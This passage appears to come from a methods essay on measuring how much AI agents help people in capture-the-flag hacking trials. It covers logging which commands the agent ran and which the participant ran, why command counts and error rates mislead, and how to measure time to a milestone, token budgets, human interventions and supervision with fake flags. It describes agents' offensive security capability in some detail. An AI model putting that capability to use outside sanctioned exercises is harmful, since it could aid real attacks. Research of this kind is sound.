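Status 22 means the web page didn't exist, and 130 means someone stopped the program with Ctrl+C. The participant stopped it at 10:14:08, looked at a word list in the folder, and at 10:14:55 entered prompt 2, "Try the passwords in words.txt."

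If the agent used non-interactive shells, a `PS0` logger would have recorded only the command that started the agent and `head words.txt`. A log of all nine commands without the actor field would look like an ordinary session by a competent person, because the median gap between commands is 17 seconds, close to the 15 seconds typical of the Masaryk trainees.

The new fields show that the participant typed only one of the nine commands but also stopped a dead end after 13 minutes. The record doesn't show whether they were watching the screen during that time or were away from it. An exit status of 0 also doesn't prove that a step succeeded, since `nmap` returns 0 even when it finds no open ports.

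Researchers can also test how much prompt 2 mattered. If they saved the state of the sandbox and the agent at 10:14:08, they can restart the agent from there many times, with and without the prompt, as Shen and colleagues did with programming agents. If the agent reaches the flag within ten minutes in 18 of 20 runs with the prompt and 8 of 20 without it, the prompt raised the chance of success by about 50 percentage points.

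### Measures that stop being comparable

**Command counts.** The Masaryk trainees entered an average of 89 commands in sessions of about two hours. In a test described by SC Media, an AI agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding a weakness that a human analyst found and exploited in about five minutes. A high count may be a sign of effort when a person enters the commands, but it may only reflect how quickly an agent can issue them.

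Repetition has the same problem, because every in-class team at CSAW built features such as retries and loop detection into its agent, so the number of repeats depended partly on a setting in the code. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* points out that a clear success criterion in the task, such as a flag, also pushes agents to keep working after partial progress. Counting failed attempts to measure persistence would therefore also measure these design choices.

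**Typing gaps.** The gap between two of an agent's commands is the time the first command takes to run plus the time the model takes to write the next one. It may grow when the AI company's servers are busy. It doesn't show whether a person hesitated, unless the person had to approve the command.

**Error rates** are ambiguous when an agent runs the commands. A person's mistyped option may show what they don't understand, but an agent may try twenty web addresses as guesses, most of them expected to fail. Wrong flags are just as ambiguous, as the CyLab submissions show.

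Comparing only the commands that people typed doesn't solve these problems, because people with an agent type a different selection of commands. Suppose a participant without AI enters 50 routine commands with 5 errors and 10 difficult ones with 4 errors, an error rate of 15%. With an agent to handle the routine work, the same person types only the 10 difficult commands and makes the same 4 errors, so their error rate rises to 40% even though their skill hasn't changed.

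### Measures that still work

Time to a milestone is still a valid measure if a monitor on the target detects the milestone, because detection doesn't depend on who ran the commands. Timing must start at the same point in both arms, which should be before the agent is installed and configured if that setup is part of what the trial is testing.

The length of the session can still change the result. Anthropic reports that in a June 2025 contest between about 180 company teams, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. Researchers should therefore report the milestones reached at several points in the session, not just at the end.

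They should also record how many agents ran at once and how much text the models processed. 0ca divided the NeuroGrid challenges among six machines working in parallel, so one hour of elapsed time could include six hours of agent work. On a 32-step simulated attack, AISI found that models kept completing more steps as it allowed them more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). If participants in the AI arm have different budgets, some of the difference in their results will come from how much they can spend.

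Human interventions are useful to measure within the AI arm, but they have no equivalent in the control arm, where people do everything. An intervention could be any new prompt, manual command, edit, refusal or stop after the first prompt, with actions less than a minute apart counted as one. By this definition, the session above has one intervention. A simple count isn't enough because restarting a hung process requires much less security knowledge than naming the weakness in "lost pyramid". Coders who don't know whether the participant succeeded can sort interventions into technical rescues, hints, corrections and manual work.

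Researchers can compare the arms by active human time. A control participant might need 60 minutes of steady work to reach a milestone, while a participant with an agent reaches it in 16 minutes and spends 3 of them reading and typing. The second participant could supervise several attacks at once, which matters more for real-world risk than saving 44 minutes on one attack. Researchers would need window or screen records to estimate active time, since a person reading the agent's output may not touch the keyboard.

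A trial can also test supervision directly by placing a fake flag where an agent is likely to find it and counting how many participants reject it before submission. Both arms could get the same fake flag, after a general warning that the exercise may contain deception. To distinguish participants who checked the flag from those who were lucky, the researchers should ask each participant to submit the flag with the name of the weakness the attack used.
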